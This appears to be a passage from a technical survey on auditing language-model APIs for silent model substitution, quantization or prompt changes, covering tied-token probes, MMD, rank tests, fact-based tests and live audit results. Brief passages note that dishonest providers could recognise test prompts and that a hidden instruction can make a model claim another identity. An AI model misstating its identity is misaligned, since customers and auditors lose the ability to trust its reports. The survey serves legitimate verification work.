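A gradual rollout is harder to handle because some queries reach the old version and others the new one. The checker could accept a label if either version gives it, but then an altered model has two chances to pass each test. It is better for the service to state which version answered each query so that the checker can use the matching key, although a dishonest provider could still name whichever version matches the label it returned.

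The semi-fragile watermarks mentioned at the start are meant to avoid some of this work by tolerating light compression. For this, the owner needs inputs whose labels flip more often under attack than under compression. Just raising the number of allowed mismatches until the quantized model passes would also let the targeted attack through.

None of the methods in Hoque and colleagues' comparison provides such inputs for the targeted attack. Sensitive samples came closest, with almost equal flip rates for the attack and for quantization. An owner could search for inputs whose labels stay the same across a collection of compressed models but change in a collection of attacked ones. But those inputs might not work on an attack outside that collection, and an attacker could compress the model as well as adding a backdoor. An owner who knows in advance which compressed version to accept can avoid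 the problem by making a separate strict key for that version.

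## Audits of language-model services

The label test can also be used on language models, with the next token in place of the label. A customer can store a prompt with the first token that the reference model returns, and later check whether the service returns the same token for that prompt. A prompt on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place is like an input near a decision boundary, because a slight change to the weights can change which token ranks first.

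The main difference is that most services pick each token at random. The model gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, determines how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

If a model answers a prompt with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, a single "no" doesn't show whether its weights have changed. The customer has to send the prompt repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears with how often it appeared originally. The key therefore contains a sample of answers instead of a single label, and a finding that the model has changed may be a false alarm.

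### Prompts with two tied tokens

A tied prompt is far more sensitive to changes in the weights at a low temperature. Suppose "yes" and "no" have equal scores, and an edit to the weights raises the score of "yes" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the customer would need tens of thousands of answers to notice. At 0.01, the share rises to 88%, and at 0.001 the model almost always answers "yes".

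Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove a general version of this. For a prompt with only two likely tokens, their measure of how easily a small edit can be detected reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens and $a$ is how fast the edit moves their scores apart. With an exact tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token leads by a gap $g$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/\tau}$. This outweighs the growth of $1/\tau^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

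B3IT finds prompts whose most likely next tokens are tied, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. It sends random one-token prompts to the service three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. A prompt that splits 50/50 between two answers has a 75% chance of being kept.

Exact ties between scores should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ones they find to limited numerical precision and to the variation between runs described in the previous section. B3IT therefore relies partly on the same rounding that causes false alarms for image classifiers. If a provider switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, a tied prompt might start returning a single token, and B3IT could report a change although the weights were the same.

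B3IT records 50 reference answers for each tied prompt. The simplest rule reports a change if a token appears in the reference answers or the new answers but not both. This almost always detects a model that now returns only one of the two tied tokens. But with three new answers per prompt, an unchanged 50/50 prompt gives the same token all three times in 25% of cases, so with five prompts the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. Ten new answers per prompt would reduce this to about 1%.

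In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues still take three answers per prompt but use a graded measure, the total variation distance between the old and new shares of each token. If the reference is split 50/50 between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The researchers average the distance over five prompts. An unchanged model averages 0.25 and reaches 0.5 on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

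A developer with the weights can choose prompts more directly. ESF (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects sensitive prompts by analysing the numbers the model computes in its second-to-last layer, which customers of a closed model can't see.

Probabilities would also help detect changes, as they do with image classifiers, but many services withhold them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no probabilities and two returned them for only one token.

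### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer passages. They send 25 prompts to both the reference model and the service, usually collecting ten completions of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each. The similarity $k(y, y')$ of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

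$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)],$$

where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ come from the reference and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ from the service. Suppose two completions from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but completions from different sources agree at only 10. The statistic is then $12 + 12 - 20 = 4$, whereas two identical models would give about zero.

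To find out whether a statistic of 4 is unusually large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two groups and recompute the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the service 100 prompts taken from real conversations and run each prompt 100 times on their own reference copy of the model. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference copy. A token has rank 3 if it is the third most likely choice under that copy, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

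If the service's answer has a higher score than 97 of the 100 local answers, its relative rank is 0.97, with ties broken at random. When both models are the same, this rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One rank of 0.97 is therefore unremarkable, but 30 such ranks among 100 prompts would be strong evidence of a difference. To measure the deviation, the team sorts the $n$ ranks from lowest to highest, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic

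$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u_j - \frac{j - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The prompts look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to reroute them to the genuine model. But an auditor needs the reference model's probabilities to score the answers, so only someone who can run a copy of that model can use the method.

### A test based on obscure facts

A customer who only wants to know whether a reseller has swapped the model may not care about a new greeting or a different sampling temperature. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to ignore such differences. It uses facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling points of uncommon chemicals. Most models know the common facts, and a model asked about something too obscure gives a different answer each time. Questions between these extremes can tell models apart because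 one model answers them consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while other models answer differently.

In a comparison of four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time. The other three gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

The test of a reseller that offers Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs as follows:

1. The auditor asks the official service to propose facts in 15 fields and turns them into questions. One question in the set for another model, GPT-5.4, asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126 °C.
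2. The auditor repeats each question with different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree, which for boiling points means within 3 °C. For Sonnet, 224 questions remained.
3. The auditor asks the official service all 224 questions again. About three answers (1.3%) differed from the stored ones.
4. The auditor sends the questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches.

The official service's true mismatch rate could be higher than 1.3%, since three is a small number. The test therefore uses a cautious upper limit $p_0$, the rate at which three or fewer mismatches would occur only 1% of the time:

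$$\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{224}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{224-j} = 0.01,$$

which gives $p_0 \approx 0.044$. If the reseller returns $k$ mismatches, the auditor calculates the chance of getting at least $k$ with this rate, and reports a difference if the chance is below 5%.

If all 224 answers are readable, a reseller passes with at most 15 mismatches. One reseller in the study had a mismatch rate of 5.4%, or about 12 answers. The chance of at least 12 is 29%, so it passed. Another had a rate of 13.4%, or about 30 answers. The chance of at least 30 is less than one in ten million, so it failed.

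The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and Fang and colleagues warn that the probabilities depend on this. They send questions in groups of ten, so one badly handled request could produce several mismatches.

### Trials in which the change is known

Researchers can count missed changes and false alarms only when they know which model the service is running. In such trials, replacing the whole model is usually easy to detect. Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier, and it detected all of them. It raised no false alarms when they retested the 16 original services, or in another 28 retests in September 2026. Having no false alarms in 44 retests is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

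KBF missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement was in a more expensive tier, a swap that a reseller has little reason to make. Ten of the 13 involved GPT-4.1-nano, a small model whose questions more capable models could often answer correctly.

Model Equality Testing also detected nearly every replacement among 13 models, but its detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

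Quantization is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although the same approach had distinguished different models about 98% of the time in earlier work. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help either. The models they tested named at most their model family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make them claim another identity.

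Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a quantized model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that could not detect the quantized model would still score 0.05 from false alarms. Their rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on 4-bit versions of three models, but only 0.05 on the 8-bit versions of two of them and 0.13 on the third. MMD did little better on the 8-bit versions, scoring between 0.04 and 0.16.

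Gao and colleagues report better results for MMD, with a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. They found it weak only against 16-bit storage. But Cai and colleagues measured rates below 20% for smaller quantized models, even when the quantized model answered every request. The studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues also sent fewer prompts. A pass is therefore not good evidence against 8-bit storage.

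B3IT also detected other small changes well. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned, pruned or added noise to nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. MMD at temperature zero scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

Partial substitution weakens every test. Fang and colleagues used answers they had already collected to simulate a reseller that sends some requests to another model. With two rounds of questions, KBF detected this 95% of the time only if the reseller diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or at least 22% to 55% to a model of similar quality. It would often miss a reseller that diverted 10%.

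A dishonest provider may recognise the test inputs, as with image classifiers. Cai and colleagues describe this attack for public benchmarks, and B3IT's one-token prompts would probably be easy to recognise too. KBF can generate new questions that resemble normal requests, but Fang and colleagues don't claim that it would work against a reseller who can spot every test question.

### What audits of live services found

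For live services, the auditor sees only whether the answers differ from the reference. The table compares four audits.

| Method | Services tested | Period | Flagged | Reference and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers | Summer 2024 | 11 (35%) | Weights released by Meta; false alarm rate set at 5% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Four endpoints for three open models | 2025 study | 2 | Local copies; none flagged on a second type of GPU |
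| B3IT | 53 endpoints | 23 days, including late January 2026 | 8 (15%) | Each endpoint's earlier answers; changes had to last at least four days |
| KBF | 28 endpoints on six resale platforms | 2026 study | 7 (25%) | Official or other pinned services; no false alarms in 16 retests |

An endpoint here means one model at one provider. The percentages aren't comparable because B3IT tested for changes during the 23 days, while the other tests compared endpoints with a reference. The teams also didn't choose their endpoints at random, so none of the figures can be used to estimate how common the problem is across the market.

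Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, whereas a 5% false alarm rate would lead them to expect only one or two false alarms. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's answers did.

Zhu and colleagues repeated each test 500 times and counted an endpoint as different if more than half of the tests reported a difference. For both Llama endpoints, more than 95% of the tests did. The rate was 31% for a Gemma endpoint and 19% for a Mistral endpoint, compared with 6% for each of those models on a second local GPU. Although the Gemma and Mistral endpoints fell below the threshold, they may therefore also differ slightly from the reference.

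For the Mistral endpoint, MMD reported a difference every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. The test compared characters position by position, so the missing space shifted every character after it. Restoring the space reduced the rate of reported differences to 21%.

Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on only 53 of the 93 endpoints they started with. A later survey found them on 78% of 131 endpoints. Chauvin's team checked the 53 endpoints once a day and flagged one if its average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If five prompts with 50/50 splits each settled on one of their usual tokens, the average would be exactly 0.5, still not above the threshold, so this rule may well have missed smaller changes.

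One of the eight flags has a documented explanation. The provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on January 29, according to its public changelog. Two flags for DeepSeek-V3 at other providers may reflect a similar redirection that Together AI had announced six days earlier, but this is speculative.

In the KBF audit, six of the seven flagged endpoints offered Claude models and one offered GLM-4.7. Fang and colleagues mark two of the Claude results as close to the threshold. Across all 11 platforms, they flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which offered Claude models. They repeated the test three times for the worst Claude results on two platforms, but tested the other endpoints only once.

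Seven platforms each sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of these platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. This pattern is consistent with some resellers substituting models to save money, but other differences between the two services could also explain it.

Zhang and colleagues used Model Equality Testing alongside the fingerprints in their audit of shadow APIs. It covered eight model configurations at three resellers. At one reseller, the answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that a pass doesn't certify a faithful service, since the test covers only the questions in the sample.

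### What can cause a flag

A flag can have innocent or deliberate causes. The provider may have replaced the model, quantized it, or changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a service adds to every request. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which system prompt changes affected Grok, the chatbot on X. Faulty serving software can also cause a flag. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

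The methods respond differently to these causes:

| Cause | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | B3IT | KBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Detects most | Detects most | One live case confirmed | Detected all 155 |
| Quantized weights | Mixed results | Partly at 4 bits, hardly at 8 | Not in the published trials | Flagged none of nine |
| Hidden instructions | Detects jailbreaking prompts | Detects jailbreaking prompts | Not in the published trials | Usually ignores them |
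| Software or hardware | Misled by a missing space | Ignored a missing space and a new GPU | Probably sensitive | Accepted five routes to one model |

None of these tests identifies the cause by itself, but together they can narrow it down. If the rank test detects a difference and KBF doesn't, quantization or a hidden instruction is more likely than replacement. A KBF flag makes replacement more likely, but a single hidden instruction to give approximate answers raised an unaltered Kimi model's mismatch rate to 20%.

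Whether a method should ignore a hidden instruction depends on what the customer bought. Fang and colleagues ran unaltered models with different instructions, temperatures and added documents, and counted any flag as a false alarm. By this standard, Model Equality Testing raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials and KBF raised none. But Model Equality Testing assumes both sides use the same settings and tests for any difference in the answers. A researcher who needs reproducible results would want to know about a changed temperature, even if a customer worried about a substituted model wouldn't.

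KBF's usual rule accepted all nine quantized services. A more detailed paired test, which compared each answer with the reference's earlier answer, distinguished three of the five GLM-4.7 services and one of the four DeepSeek services from the reference. The test detected differences in the answers but did not establish that quantization caused them.

Identifying a substitute model requires recorded answers from candidate models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats detecting a substitution as separate from identifying the substitute and from estimating the share of requests it answers. KBF can also estimate that share if the auditor knows which model is the substitute. Otherwise, it gives a range based on a list of candidates, which is useful only if the list includes the real substitute.

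### Open weights and closed models

If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them, check the digest and use the copy as the reference in any of the tests above. The customer can also test a suspected cause, for example by quantizing the copy to 8 bits and checking whether its answers match the service's answers better than the unquantized copy's do. But the largest open models need more computing power than most users have. Gao and colleagues give Llama 3.1 405B as an example.

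Outsiders can't compute a closed model's hash value or run a copy of it, so they have to compare its current answers with earlier ones. Unless the provider offers attestation, a customer who monitors the developer's own service with B3IT can learn that it has changed since the first check, but not whether it was running the advertised model when that check was made.

A reseller's customer can use the developer's service as the reference, as long as the reference hasn't changed. Fang and colleagues found that all 16 of their reference services still matched their recorded answers after seven weeks. After nine weeks, the mismatch rate for one Qwen model had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and they reproduced the change on the developer's official service. When they retested 11 services after 179 days, ten still matched, but the mismatch rate for the eleventh, GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An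 auditor still using the answers recorded in March could have blamed an honest reseller of GLM-5 for the change. Retesting the official service on the same day as the reseller's would prevent this mistake.
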